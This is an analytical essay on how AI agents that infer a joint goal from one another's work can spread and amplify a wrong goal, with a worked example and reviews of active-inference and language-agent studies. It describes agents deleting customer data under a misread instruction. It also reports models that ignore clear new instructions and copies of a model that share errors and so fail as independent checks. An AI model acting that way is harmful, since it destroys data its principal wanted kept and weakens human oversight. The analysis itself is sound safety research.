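# Whether AI agents that infer one another's goals can amplify a wrong goal across a team

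## Predicting a partner, and how a wrong goal might spread

Joint action is the coordination of two or more agents in space and time to change something in the world, as when two people carry a sofa downstairs. Pesquita, Whitwell and Enns (2017), in *Predictive joint-action model*, take that definition from earlier psychologists and add an account in which each partner predicts what the other will do, compares the prediction with what happens, and revises their understanding of what they are doing together. If AI agents, which now work in teams as well, coordinate by a similar loop, one agent's mistake about the goal can enter the loop, and the team might then correct the mistake or become more confident in it.

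Suppose a mail-order firm asks three AI agents, A, B and C, to "clean up the duplicate customer records" before a move to a new database. The firm is their principal, the party on whose behalf they act. The joint goal is the outcome the firm wants, which is to merge each pair of duplicates so that both order histories survive. Agent A interprets the instruction differently and starts deleting the older copy of each pair. It now has a misspecified goal, one that differs from what its principal intended. The agents have split the database by surname and A has a head start, so B and C can see A's finished files when they begin, but not its reasoning.

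B has to infer the joint goal from the state of A's files. To do this, it needs a generative model, an internal account of how hidden causes (here the goal) produce what an agent can observe (here the files). In their review *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr (2026), two proponents of the predictive theory of the brain, split such a model into two parts. The prior gives the probability of each cause before the observation, and the likelihood gives the probability of the observation under each cause.

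From its own reading of the instruction, B starts with a prior of 80% for merging and 20% for deleting (all figures here are invented for illustration). It then opens A's files and finds that the older copies are gone, along with their order histories. Under B's model, files like that are 80% likely if the job is deletion. They are 10% likely if the job is merging, since A might mean to bring the histories back in a later pass or might have made a mistake. The observation is eight times as probable under deletion, so by Bayes' theorem B's odds on deletion rise from 1:4 to 2:1. Its posterior, the belief after the observation, is 67% for deletion. If B's model didn't allow for a colleague who misreads instructions, the 10% might be 1%, and the same files would raise the posterior to 95%.

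The calculation is easier in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence can then be added instead of multiplied. In base 2, B starts at −2, A's files add 3, and B ends at +1. Zero means even odds, and each increase of 1 doubles the odds.

Precision is the weight an agent gives to a signal. In statistics it is the inverse of the variance, and if the noise is normally distributed, halving the precision halves the change in log-odds. If B thinks A is careless, it might move by 1.5 instead of 3 and end at −0.5, which is a 41% probability of deletion, so it would keep merging. Active inference also covers action. An agent whose model disagrees with what it observes can revise the model or act on the world until the two agree. B could conclude that the goal is deletion, or it could fetch the lost order histories from the backup.

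### Wanting a goal and believing in one

A might instead have deleted the data because its developers had trained it to want small databases, whatever the firm asked for. The files would look the same. A goal in this sense is a preference for an outcome that an agent's makers have built it or told it to bring about. In the original story, A wants whatever the firm wants but has a false belief about what that is. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) distinguishes beliefs from desires by direction of fit. A belief works well when it changes to fit the world, and a desire works well when the world changes to fit it.

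Bayesian updating changes the probabilities an agent assigns to hypotheses, so it does not directly change the agent's preferences. B could treat a colleague's work as evidence about the team's task and become certain that the task was to delete data, while its own preference for keeping data stayed the same.

Active inference deliberately blurs the distinction between belief and desire. *Hierarchical Active Inference*, a theoretical paper from 2018, explains that the mathematics treats a preferred outcome as one with high prior probability, so an agent acts to get what it "expects" to get. Yon and colleagues object that one state cannot be both a belief and a desire. A prediction needs high precision to drive action, but giving more precision to predictions means giving less to evidence, so a prediction that works as a desire is no longer a belief that evidence can change. Krupnik (2025),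 in *Born to act*, replies that the dichotomy is unnecessary and recasts desire as a kind of inference, partly about how precise an agent's plans are. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, think the conflict is only apparent because the everyday distinction still holds even though the equations have no term called desire.

Examining the question about teams doesn't require settling this, because the formal model closest to it keeps beliefs separate from preferences. In *Interactive inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022), each of two simulated agents has an array D for its starting beliefs, including its belief about the joint goal, and an array C for the outcomes it prefers. The update equations revise the agent's estimate of the hidden state, its plan and its precision, but not C.

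The question therefore concerns only agents that want to do the team's job and have to infer what it is. An agent built to do what its principal asks is one example. As long as such an agent misunderstands the request, it can do as much damage as it would with a wrong desire. The error can still begin with a bad preference. If A deletes data because it wants small databases, B and C will still treat A's files as evidence about the joint goal and form a false belief about it. They do not acquire A's preference this way. That would require something else, such as a developer retraining them on A's output.

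### Spread, amplification and entrenchment

A wrong goal spreads when more team members come to hold it. It is amplified when confidence in it rises beyond what the team's combined evidence supports. It is entrenched when it survives evidence that would have corrected it if the team had pooled that evidence properly.

A wrong goal can spread without being amplified. Suppose the firm gave its instruction to A alone, and A's reading favoured deletion by 8 to 1, or +3. B and C start at even odds with only A's files to go on, and both arrive at +3, or 89%. All three agents are now wrong, so the goal has spread. But each is only as confident as A's single reading warrants, and when the firm writes the next morning to ask where the order histories went, all three drop the goal. Amplification can also occur without spread. If A finds its own log entry from the day before and mistakes it for a colleague's,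 it goes from +3 to +6, about 98%, with no other agent involved.

In the original case B and C had also read the instruction, and each leaned towards merging at −2. If the three agents had compared readings, the sum would have been 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, or 33% for deletion, and the team would have leaned the right way. Instead B sees A's files, moves to +1 and starts deleting. C opens the files of both, counts each set as a separate reading of the instruction, and reaches −2 + 3 + 3 = +4, or 94%. A then looks at what B and C have done, counts both in the same way, and reaches +9, or 99.8%. None of them has learned anything new about what the firm wants since reading the instruction. If the firm then sent a rather vague reminder, worth −5, it would move the pooled team from −1 to −6 and settle the question against deletion, but A would only drop to +4, still 94% for deletion.

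The agents in this toy model are naive because they never consider whether a colleague has copied another. A less naive C, knowing that B had already looked at A's files, would give B's deletions almost no weight and stop at about +1, which would remove most of the false confidence. C would still be wrong, though, because B's doubts about deletion left no trace in B's files.

### The argument in five premises

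The worry, then, runs as follows.

1. Agents are unsure of the joint goal and infer it partly from one another.
2. They act on what they infer, so the inference returns to its source.
3. The receiver counts what returns as new evidence.
4. Evidence from the world or from the principal is too weak to offset this.
5. No member's own model rejects the error independently.

If all five premises hold, one member's wrong goal can spread, and the team can become more confident in it than the evidence warrants. Spread requires little more than agents that learn the goal from each other and too little correction. The excess confidence comes from the double counting in premise 3. Without double counting, the team could still agree on a wrong goal, but its confidence would roughly match the evidence.

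Psychologists generally accept that partners can differ about a goal they supposedly share. Pesquita and colleagues note that each partner's representation of the goal may differ somewhat from the other's, but they don't develop the point. Maisto and colleagues model this uncertainty formally. Their agents must press a red or a blue button together in a maze. Each agent starts with probabilities for who will press which button, updates them from its partner's movements, and chooses its own movements partly so that the partner can interpret them. Premises 1 and 2 hold by design in this model, so it is not evidence of how often they hold among language-model agents, the kind that companies deploy.

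For language agents, the most striking evidence on premise 1 comes from an experiment on agents working alone. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took decision points from real runs in three text environments and replaced the task description with the meaningless string "xxxx". They left the record of earlier actions, the current observation and the menu of possible actions unchanged, and told the model that it could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, a simulated household, in 36.7% in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, and in 94.6% in WebShop, an online shop. In ALFWorld, it acted 99.7% of the time when the record pointed to an obvious next step, but 28.9% when there was a real choice to make. Premise 1 requires agents that treat half-finished work as a sufficient guide to what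 comes next. But the earlier actions in this experiment were not a teammate's, and the experiment measured whether the model acted, so the result shows a readiness to continue visible work but doesn't show that the model inferred anyone's goal.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues bears on premise 4, that correction from the principal is weak. They fine-tuned smaller open models on demonstrations and, during training, tested them with the task replaced by a different, clearly stated one for which the recorded next action was wrong. In most settings, the models took the recorded action more often as training went on, while their attention to the words of the task description declined overall. One fine-tuned model followed the context instead of the clear new instruction, putting the phone it was holding in a drawer after correctly restating that two cellphones belonged in the safe. The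 fine-tuning runs did not include the largest models, so it is uncertain how far this result carries over to them.

A fair objection to premise 1 is that language-model agents may read each other too badly for any loop to start. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of identical models in a survival game whose tasks often need two or more players. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary tasks and only 4.2% for coordinated ones. When the researchers removed abilities one at a time, communication mattered most for coordination, so the agents do use one another's messages, though not very well. I don't find that weakness very reassuring, because an agent that makes poor use of what its partners know will also miss their corrections.

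That weakness offers little comfort, because an agent that makes poor use of what its partners know will also miss their corrections.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a log from a simulated household that shows the failure on a small scale. Three agents had to put a picture frame on a particular cabinet, with a tight limit on messages. Agent 0 knew it was cabinet 43, in a kitchen it could not enter. Agent 1 knew where the frame was but not where it should go, so it guessed cabinet 40 and told agent 2 to take the frame there. Agent 2 did so and reported back, and agent 1 announced that all goals were complete. Agent 0 was busy with its own subtasks for fifteen turns and sent the correct cabinet number at turn 16, when agent 2 had no messages left and the episode was nearly over.

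An agent sent its partner a guess as an instruction, the partner returned finished work, and the guess became the goal. The log shows that the wrong goal spread and that it persisted even though the team had all along known enough to correct it. It is harder to say whether the log shows amplification, because nobody measured how confident agent 1 was before and after. Similarly, of the 40 failures that Juneja and colleagues audited by hand, 7 involved an agent that passed on a crucial fact only after a partner had acted on a wrong guess. The audit covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often this happens in teams generally.

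Premise 5 concerns the last safeguard, a teammate whose own model finds the error implausible. Two checkers who each miss an error 20% of the time will both miss it 4% of the time if their mistakes are independent, and 20% of the time if they always make the same ones. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured where language models fall in that range by having three copies of a model infer things about a teammate, in tasks that included the cooperative card game Hanabi. From GPT-5.4-mini to the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, a single observer's error rate fell from 32% to 11%. The chance that all three observers misread the teammate fell only from 16% to 9%, whereas independent errors would have given 3.4% and 0.15%. The better model made fewer mistakes, but its copies shared most of those that remained. The study measured misreadings of a teammate, not of a joint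 goal, and agents can share a model without being copies, but the result makes premise 5 easy to believe for a team of copies.

### How much of the brain theory the argument needs

Predictive processing, the theory behind this picture of joint action, is contested as an account of the brain. Friston and Parr argue that it yields specific hypotheses about anatomy and physiology, such as that connections running up the cortical hierarchy carry prediction errors and those running down carry predictions. Samara (2026), in *Predict this*, describes it as a family of frameworks with mixed support and too much freedom in how they explain results. Her main example is precision. If anxious people do worse at sensing their own heartbeat, a researcher can attribute this to overly precise expectations or to imprecise bodily signals, and either explanation will fit unless the researcher committed to one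 beforehand. She asks researchers to state in advance what the brain is predicting, how they will measure error, which kind of uncertainty they mean, how the error is reduced, and at least one result that would favour a rival account.

Other critics go further. Brette (2026), in *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation*, denies that the theory's best-known version explains anticipation, and *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) lists findings that would refute it, such as neural responses that stay the same when events violate expectations. Sympathisers also disagree among themselves. Gallagher and Allen (2016), in *Active inference, enactivism and the hermeneutics of social cognition*, distinguish three readings of the theory and favour one on which people can attune themselves to each other without representing each other's mental states.

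Nejat, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, used ten language models to score 31 papers on their support for three core hypotheses of predictive processing. Average scores were positive for all three, and lowest for the claim that prediction errors occur throughout the brain. The collection includes theoretical papers by the people who developed the framework, so the scores partly reflect what its advocates assert.

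The argument about AI teams does not depend on most of this. *Predictive coding in psychopathology* (2026) separates the core Bayesian claims about inference and learning from assumptions about how neurons carry them out, and only the Bayesian claims matter here. Findings about people would not automatically transfer to AI agents anyway. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* (Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017) reviews evidence that humans predict other humans better than they predict typical machines. The argument needs agents that assign a higher probability to a goal when they see a colleague pursuing it, but they need not be good Bayesians. Premise 3 describes a clear error in Bayesian updating, and a team that never made it would be safe from this kind of amplification.

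## What it means for agents to share a model

To infer a goal from a colleague's work, an agent needs a model of how goals shape work, and the easiest one to use is its own. B can ask what goal would have led it to leave files like A's. This shortcut works well when A and B are alike, and much of the theory of joint action assumes that partners share a model. But theorists use "share" in several senses, and these kinds of sharing have different effects on a wrong goal.

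### Two birds and one song

Friston and Frith (2015), in *A Duet for one*, start from a puzzle about two brains that try to predict each other. If one or the other of them causes everything that either senses, the first brain has to model the second. But the second is also modelling the first, so the first brain's model has to include the second's model of it, and so on without end.

The regress disappears if the brains are similar and each attributes its own behaviour and its partner's to the same kind of cause. Two people singing a hymn don't need a theory of each other's minds as long as both know the hymn and their place in it. Each can predict the next note from the hymn, whoever sings it.

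Friston and Frith tested the idea on simulated songbirds. Each bird's generative model consists of two Lorenz attractors, chaotic systems of equations in which tiny initial differences soon grow large. The slower system switches the faster one on and off, and the faster one sets the pitch and loudness of the chirps. A bird uses the same model to sing and to listen. When it sings, it predicts the sensations of singing, and its reflexes make the predictions come true. When it listens, it adjusts its estimate of the hidden states until the predicted song matches what it hears.

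A singing bird hears itself after a slight delay, and if it gives its hearing full precision, the constant mismatch garbles the song. Friston and Frith therefore cut the precision of hearing by a factor of about seven while a bird sings. They also raise the precision of the signals that drive its vocal reflexes, and keep that precision very low while the bird listens. Only these two settings distinguish "I am singing" from "you are singing", because the hidden states don't indicate which bird is singing.

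The two birds started in random states and took turns, one singing for two seconds while the other listened. When they could not hear each other, their expectations followed unrelated paths, as expected of chaotic systems, but when they could, they synchronised almost at once. By the end of its first turn as listener, a bird had inferred the singer's hidden states well enough to continue the song where the singer had stopped. The song kept changing and both birds changed with it, so the listener was not simply repeating what it had heard.

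In mathematics, two systems show generalised synchrony when the state of one can be predicted from the state of the other, even if the two look different. The simulated birds reached a stricter form, in which their states match one for one. Friston and Frith attribute this to the birds' identical prior expectations, and say the simulation worked only because both birds had the same generative model. They therefore claim that such brains do not predict each other but "predict themselves".

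The birds in this simulation hear only each other, so no song can be wrong, and their prediction errors shrink as long as they agree. If they had been following a score, a bird that lost its place would presumably have drawn its listener to the same wrong place, and the two would have been just as well synchronised. This is an inference from the set-up, which Friston and Frith did not test, but their remarks on teaching lend it some support. A novice has vague priors and gives a lot of weight to prediction errors, so the novice's view changes a lot and the expert's only a little. An agent confident of a wrong goal would be in the expert's position.

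### Models that leave out who acts

*A predictive processing framework for joint action and communication* (Pezzulo, Knoblich and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory of human joint action on a similar idea. In this theory, partners use agent-neutral models, which predict the outcome of the joint action no matter who brings it about. Such a model might predict that a sofa will tip if its lower end rises too late, whoever is holding that end. Older theories, by contrast, give each person one model for their own actions and another for their partner's.

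The theory claims that people who act together use agent-neutral models, meaning models that don't specify who does what. It also claims that people update these models by shaping each other's predictions, verbally and nonverbally, and that the models let partners divide up roles as they go. The last claim makes sense because an agent-neutral model doesn't have to change when two people swap roles.

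Some evidence that people use such models comes from *Avoiding Accidents at the Champagne Reception* (Pezzulo, Iodice and colleagues, 2017), in which two people lifted glasses from each other's trays while trying to keep the trays level. Pairs did better when they lifted at the same moment than when they took turns. Predicting their own lift seemed to help people compensate for their partner's, much as one hand prepares for what the other is about to do. The researchers conclude only that acting simultaneously may allow an agent-neutral stance.

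Good coordination can also have a simpler cause than a shared model. In *Helping the waiter to hold his tray*, Ferreiro, Frith and Bahrami (2021) tested visitors to a London art gallery. Two people holding a tray with one hand each kept it about as steady as one person using both hands when someone else lifted a beaker off it. Ferreiro and colleagues think the partners felt each other's movements through the rigid tray. This can't explain the champagne experiment, where the trays were separate, but it means smooth teamwork is weak evidence of a shared model.

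*Representing relations between individual contributions* (Friebe, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2026) limits the claim further. Pairs of people recreated a black-and-white pattern, each rotating one half. Before a round, one cue could show whether the two halves needed the same move or different moves, and another could show a participant their own move or their partner's. A participant who knew their partner's move and how the two moves were related could work out their own. In the third experiment, the cue about the relation cut average response times, adjusted for errors, from 513 to 444 milliseconds when people also knew their partner's move, and from 543 to 521 milliseconds when they knew neither move.

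In the first experiment, though, people who already knew their own move got no measurable benefit from the cue. With 24 participants per experiment, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Still, people seem to think about the joint action when it helps them with their own part, rather than by default. Friebe and colleagues warn that tasks with tighter timing might give a different result.

### When partners' models differ

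It is hard to give two people different models without also making them behave differently. In *Musical interaction is influenced by underlying predictive models and musical expertise*, Heggli, Konvalinka and colleagues (2019) managed it with two rhythms. One was a plain four beats to the bar at 120 beats per minute, and the other was the three-beat part of a three-against-four pattern at 160. Both have a tap every half second, but the bar lasts 2 seconds in the first and 1.5 in the second, so the musicians make the same taps while counting differently.

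The final sample was 22 skilled musicians in 11 pairs. Each heard only their partner's taps. The researchers told them that they would always be tapping the same pattern. The taps did match, but in half of the joint trials the partners were counting different rhythms without being told. These mismatched pairs were significantly less synchronised at the start of a trial. They recovered quickly, though each trial had only ten seconds of tapping. The researchers excluded one further pair for working out that the rhythms differed, so the others apparently did not notice.

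Agents with different goals could look just as harmonious as long as their goals call for the same actions. For example, merging duplicate records and deleting them both begin with finding the duplicates. During that phase, A and B would agree on what to do, and B would have no reason to suspect that A had misread the instruction.

*Successful coordination emerges from aligned self-predictions in a dynamic motor interaction* (Putra and Kano, 2026) studied differences that people brought to a shared task. Participants hit a ball against a wall, both alone and in turns with a partner, while wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. People tend to look ahead to where they expect the ball to bounce, so their gaze reveals their predictions. The analysis covered 70 people in 64 pairs, and a pair counted as well coordinated if it did better than the partners' solo scores would suggest.

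The best predictor of coordination was how similar the partners' gaze errors had been when each played alone. A statistical model using this similarity and the number of corrective eye movements classified 75% of pairs correctly. That figure is probably a little too high, because Putra and Kano chose the two measures after seeing which mattered most in the same 64 pairs. In the better pairs, the hitters predicted the results of their own shots more precisely, while the receivers' predictions of their partner's shots were often less precise. This fits Friston and Frith's idea quite well. Partners may not need to predict each other in detail if each behaves as the other would.

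Putra and Kano also estimated how much players relied on evidence from the current exchange rather than on prior expectations. The weight on current evidence was 0.37 in the better pairs and 0.81 in the others. These weights are hard to interpret as precisions, because the published formula gives evidence more weight as it gets noisier, whereas the usual rule gives it less. If the general pattern is right, good partners rely more on what they already expect. This makes sense in a ball game, where expectations built up over many shots are mostly correct, but it would make a team with a wrong goal slow to notice the mistake.

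### Keeping the partner's beliefs apart

Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, object that most active-inference models of cooperation, interactive inference among them, assume partners with the same model and the same goals. Real partners often know different things and want different things. Their own agent therefore keeps four sets of beliefs:

- its beliefs about its own state, such as where it is;
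- its beliefs about the world;
- its beliefs about the partner's state;
- its beliefs about what the partner believes about the world.

Because these are separate, the agent can combine them in different ways. Suppose it has seen someone eat an apple while its partner was away. It can combine the partner's position with the partner's outdated beliefs to predict that the partner will go to where the apple was, or with its own beliefs to predict that the partner will find nothing there. When it plans, it first works out what the partner is likely to do given the partner's beliefs, then weighs its own options against each possibility.

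Pitliya and colleagues tested this on a three-by-three grid with two agents, at most one of which could model its partner. In one task, the agents started in opposite corners and had to swap places. The shortest route for both led through the centre, and agents that collided got stuck permanently. Two ordinary agents collided in the centre and got stuck. The agent that modelled its partner expected the other to take the centre, so it went around.

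The other task was a search for apples. Both agents knew of one apple, equally far from each, and only one agent could eat it. Ordinary agents both went for it, so one wasted the trip. The agent that modelled its partner left that apple alone and explored another cell, where it found another. Finding it was partly luck, since apples appeared at random.

These runs illustrate the method but do not show how often it works, since Pitliya and colleagues did not report averages over many runs. For the question of wrong goals, it matters more that the agent knew its partner's goal from the start. The designers specified the partner's preferences in a separate part of the agent's model.

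In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026), the agent infers more of this for itself. The agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Each agent models its partner as having the same structure as itself, and uses the partner's behaviour to estimate parameters such as how readily it returns cooperation. Better prediction alone did not make selfish agents cooperate; they also had to give weight to the partner's payoff. So an agent can work out its partner's goal without adopting it, which matches the earlier distinction between believing in a goal and wanting it.

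Tison and Poirier (2021), in *Active Inference and Cooperative Communication*, doubt that people cooperate by aligning their mental states, or that they communicate in order to align them. Two people carrying a couch, for example, need different expectations, because one has to expect to walk forwards and the other backwards. A defender of the alignment theory can reply that the two agree on the overall plan and that their different movements follow from it. Tison and Poirier answer that much of what people say while carrying is like "go forward, not backward", which is meant to change what the other person does. Similarly, a mother who tells her son to tie his shoes isn't satisfied if he merely comes to want them tied. They also cite experiments in which partners who copied each other's word choices indiscriminately did worse on a joint task.

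This is a good argument about what communication is for, but it doesn't show that partners can do without agreement on the joint goal. Tison and Poirier themselves judge how much alignment is useful by the goals of the joint action. The argument does add a way for a wrong goal to do damage. If A simply orders C to delete a batch of records, C can comply without forming any view about what the firm wants. The records are still lost, but C has no false belief to correct and may well stop as soon as someone countermands the order.

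### Five things that agents can share

Partners can share a model in at least five senses, each with a rough counterpart among language-model agents.

| What the agents share | In a formal model | Among language-model agents | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The same hidden causes, linked in the same way | Architecture, the design of the neural network | What each has learned |
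| Parameters | The same probabilities on those links | Weights, the numbers that training adjusts | Instructions and information |
| Prior about the goal | The same starting probabilities for each goal | System prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before it starts | What each observes later |
| Evidence | The same observations | Common context or memory, text that all of them read | How each interprets it |
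| Mutual knowledge of the goal | Each knows the goal, knows that the others know it, and so on | A task statement in a place that all of them know they all read | Roles, skills and other knowledge |

The counterparts match only loosely, particularly for structure. The designer of an active-inference agent specifies the hidden causes by hand. The architecture of a language model does little to determine which causes the model will represent, because that depends mostly on training and is stored in the weights. A system prompt is also only part of a prior, so two models with different weights can be given the same prompt and start with different priors about the goal.

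Agents can share all or only part of a model. The agents of Albarracin and colleagues assume that their partners' models have the same structure but different parameters. In *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025) gave 100 simulated birds identical internal models, and each bird inferred its own heading from those of its neighbours. When a predator appeared, the birds that sensed it fled in random directions, and their alarm passed to neighbours that had not sensed it. The birds had the same model but different evidence, and none represented a joint goal. The disruption came faster once a large flock had formed, although the rule for passing on alarm was the same.

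Agents can also share a prior about the goal without knowing that they share it. Suppose the mail-order firm sends the same instruction to A, B and C in three private messages. When B finds that A has been deleting records, it can't tell whether A misread the message or received a different one. If the firm had posted the instruction once, in a channel that all three knew they were all reading, B could rule out a different message. Agents can also share evidence without sharing parameters. Two models from different companies might read the same log of A's deletions, and one might infer that the deletions were part of the plan while the other infers that they were a mistake.

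### Representing a partner's mistake

Sharing any of these things does not by itself let an agent represent the possibility that its partner has the wrong goal. The agent's model also needs separate variables for what the team is supposed to do and what the partner is trying to do. If B's model has only a variable for "what we are doing", B can conclude that the team is merging or that it is deleting, but not that the team is supposed to be merging while A is deleting. If B concludes that the team is merging, it has to treat A's odd files as noise.

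A small calculation, again with invented figures, shows the cost. B starts with its prior of 80% for merging. Suppose that A reads instructions correctly 90% of the time, and that files like A's are 90% likely if A is trying to delete and 1% likely if A is trying to merge. After B has looked at one batch of files, its beliefs are:

- 67% that the job is deletion and A is right;
- 30% that the job is merging and A has misread it;
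- 3% that the job is merging and A is doing it in some roundabout way.

The probability of deletion is still 67%, as it was when B had a single variable and treated A's possible mistakes as noise. The extra variable has so far not changed B's view of the job, but it has given B a good reason to ask, because B now sees a 30% chance that A is making a mistake.

The two versions of B reach different estimates when A finishes a second batch in the same style. With a single variable, B treats the new files as fresh evidence about the job, multiplies its odds by eight again and reaches 94% for deletion. With two variables, B was already almost sure that A was deleting, so its estimate rises only from 67% to 69%. A hundred more batches would leave it at 69%, because A's work can't be better evidence about the job than A's reading of the instruction, which is right nine times in ten.

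The single-variable B commits a form of the double counting in premise 3, and one colleague who keeps working is enough to cause it. To avoid this, B needs to represent A's goal separately from the team's, and to infer A's goal instead of assuming it. B doesn't need a complete copy of A's mind, and it can still use an agent-neutral model to predict how the database will turn out. Nobody writes such variables into a language model by hand, so whether a language-model agent keeps the two goals separate depends on its training and on the instructions in its prompt about what to track.

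B also needs a basis for the 90% figure. If it judges A's reliability by asking how it would have read the instruction itself, it is again using its own model as a guide to A. This works when A makes mistakes that B would not. But copies of a model tend to share their mistakes, so if B runs on the same weights as A, it may see nothing wrong with A's misreading.

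## How two agents settle on a joint goal by watching each other

Maisto and colleagues designed the agents in their interactive inference model to infer the joint goal partly from one another (premise 1) and to act on what they infer (premise 2). Although the model assumes these premises, it can show what follows from them. In one control run, the researchers removed premise 1 to see what difference it made.

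### The maze and the model

The maze has 21 squares, which form a square corridor around the edge and two straight corridors that cross in the middle. The grey agent starts halfway along one edge, and the white agent starts opposite. A red button and a blue button lie on either side of the central square. Each agent can reach either button in three moves through the centre or five around the edge. It can also wait. A trial succeeds if both agents end at the same button at the same time.

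With two agents and two buttons, there are four possible joint goals: both press red, both press blue, white presses red while grey presses blue, or white presses blue while grey presses red. Each agent assigns a probability to all four. Four parts of its generative model matter most here:

- D3, the prior over the joint goals at the start of a trial;
- C4, the agent's preferences among outcomes, which favour winning over losing;
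- A3, the link from the agents' positions to the joint goals;
- A4, the link from positions to outcomes, which defines a win.

Agents infer the goal through A3, which scores how strongly a square suggests each button. For blue, with the terms slightly rearranged, the score is:

distance to red ÷ (distance to red + distance to blue) × (1.5 − highest prior probability)

The first factor rises as a square gets closer to blue. The second factor is 1 when the agent considers two joint goals equally likely, and it falls to 0.5 when the agent is certain of one, so certainty makes positions less salient to the agent.

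The model calculates the likelihood of a joint goal by multiplying the scores of the two agents' squares, so an agent's own square counts in the same way as its partner's. Suppose an agent has ruled out the two split goals and steps towards red on a guess. Under this formula, its new position is evidence that both should press red. Maisto and colleagues don't discuss this consequence, which is a small version of premise 2 that needs only one agent.

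### One cycle

Suppose white has just moved. The next cycle, from grey's side, runs as follows.

1. Grey receives white's position and last move, along with its own position.
2. Grey updates its probabilities for the four joint goals. It assumes that white acts efficiently, so a step towards red makes red more probable.
3. Grey infers a plan for both agents. It compares 25 sequences of moves, and each covers white's part as well as its own, though grey can carry out only its own.
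4. Grey draws its next move at random, with better plans more likely to supply it.
5. White receives grey's new position and begins the same cycle.

Agents rank the plans by expected free energy, the sum of two terms, and prefer plans with lower totals. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probability distribution of outcomes an agent predicts differs from the distribution it prefers. This term favours short routes to a win. The second term is how uncertain the agent expects its observations to be in the states the plan leads to, and it favours moves that make the situation clearer.

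In step 5, white treats grey's move as evidence about the goal, but that move depends on what grey inferred from white. If white's first step was a guess, grey's move may reflect that guess.

### Two agents that don't know the colour

In Simulation 1, neither agent knows which button to press. Each starts with a 50% probability that the goal is for both to press red and 50% that it is for both to press blue, and they play 100 trials. An agent's belief at the end of one trial becomes its prior for the next, but a fixed factor first shrinks it so that neither colour starts above 70%. Maisto and colleagues added this cap because agents often ended a trial completely sure of the goal, and carrying that certainty forward would have made it hard for them to change their minds.

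The pair made some errors in the first trials, then agreed on a colour and mostly succeeded. Occasionally, the researchers reversed white's belief, assigning a probability of 0.7 to the colour it had considered less likely. The pair then usually failed for one or a few trials before agreeing again.

They also ran the simulation 100 times and averaged the results for each of the first 15 trials. The success rate rose from 50%, the chance level, to above 90% within a few trials. The KL divergence between the two agents' beliefs began low because both were equally unsure. It rose while the agents tried out different ideas about the goal, then fell as they settled on one.

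In the control, the researchers made A3 uniform, so positions carried no information about goals. Success dropped sharply. The agents kept switching between red and blue, and their beliefs did not converge, even though they still learned after each trial whether they had won. In this model, then, agreement depends on premise 1.

Feedback may have helped so little because the agents in this simulation win whenever they are at the same button, whatever its colour. If both are at red, they win whether the joint goal was red or blue, so the win doesn't change the odds between the two goals. Maisto and colleagues suggest that giving feedback more weight could have improved the result, but that would require a win to carry some information about the goal's colour.

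The reversals are the nearest thing in these simulations to a wrong goal, because white gets a new belief without any evidence for it. Maisto and colleagues describe the pair as realigning on the new goal, so grey apparently came to share this unsupported belief. It is unclear how often this happened, because the published results don't include a count of which agent gave way. With both agents at 0.7 for opposite colours, neither has an obvious advantage, and one might expect grey to prevail about half the time. The 2022 preprint by Maisto and colleagues describes the reversal as setting white's belief to 1. Evidence can't change a belief held with certainty, so in that version white could not have given way during the trial. But the preprint has the same cap, which would have lowered white's belief to 0.7 at most before the next trial, and from then on either agent could have yielded.

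### A leader and a follower

In Simulation 2, white is the leader and knows that both agents should press red. It is sure that it will press red itself but unsure what grey will do, so its prior is 50% that both will press red and 50% that grey will press blue instead. Grey, the follower, knows only that both must press the same button, so it starts with even odds on the two colours. The leader counts only both pressing red as a win, while the follower still counts any match.

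The leader can take the short route through the centre or the long one around the edge. On the short route, the follower can't tell which button the leader is heading for until the last move, because every earlier square is equally far from both. The long route is an example of legible action, which means moving in a way that makes one's goal easy to infer. The table gives the leader's score for red divided by its score for blue after each move. These values were calculated for this report from the formula, on a regular grid, and do not appear in the published results.

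| Leader's move | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | At the red button | 2.2 |
| 4 | | 3.0 |
| 5 | | At the red button |

The follower carries its belief from one move to the next, so these modest ratios multiply. The first four together favour red by about 15 to 1 before the leader has reached the button. This treats the four steps as separate pieces of evidence, although the leader chose the route only once, so there is some double counting even here.

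In one example run of 30 trials, the pair failed in the first two and pressed red together in the other 28. Over 100 repetitions, the leader strongly preferred the long route for about the first five trials and was more likely to take the short one from the tenth trial on. The leader's prior leaves the follower's choice uncertain, and expected free energy favors moves that reduce uncertainty, so the leader takes the longer route to signal its goal until the follower seems to know it. When Maisto and colleagues removed the uncertainty term from expected free energy, the leader took the long route significantly less often and the pair took longer to align.

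People do something similar. *Joint Action*, a review of research on human coordination, describes experiments in which leaders lifted their hands higher than necessary so that followers could recognise the target. Maisto and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment with the same maze, people were likely to take the short route only when they thought their partner had very little uncertainty left.

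In this model, an agent needs no special mechanism to lead. It leads if its belief about the joint goal is strong and its partner's is weak, whether or not its belief is correct. In Simulation 1, one agent can end up leading by chance.

### If the goal is wrong

Neither simulation includes a principal who wants a particular button and whom the agents misunderstand. The consequences of adding one can be derived from the model's definitions, but Maisto and colleagues do not report them.

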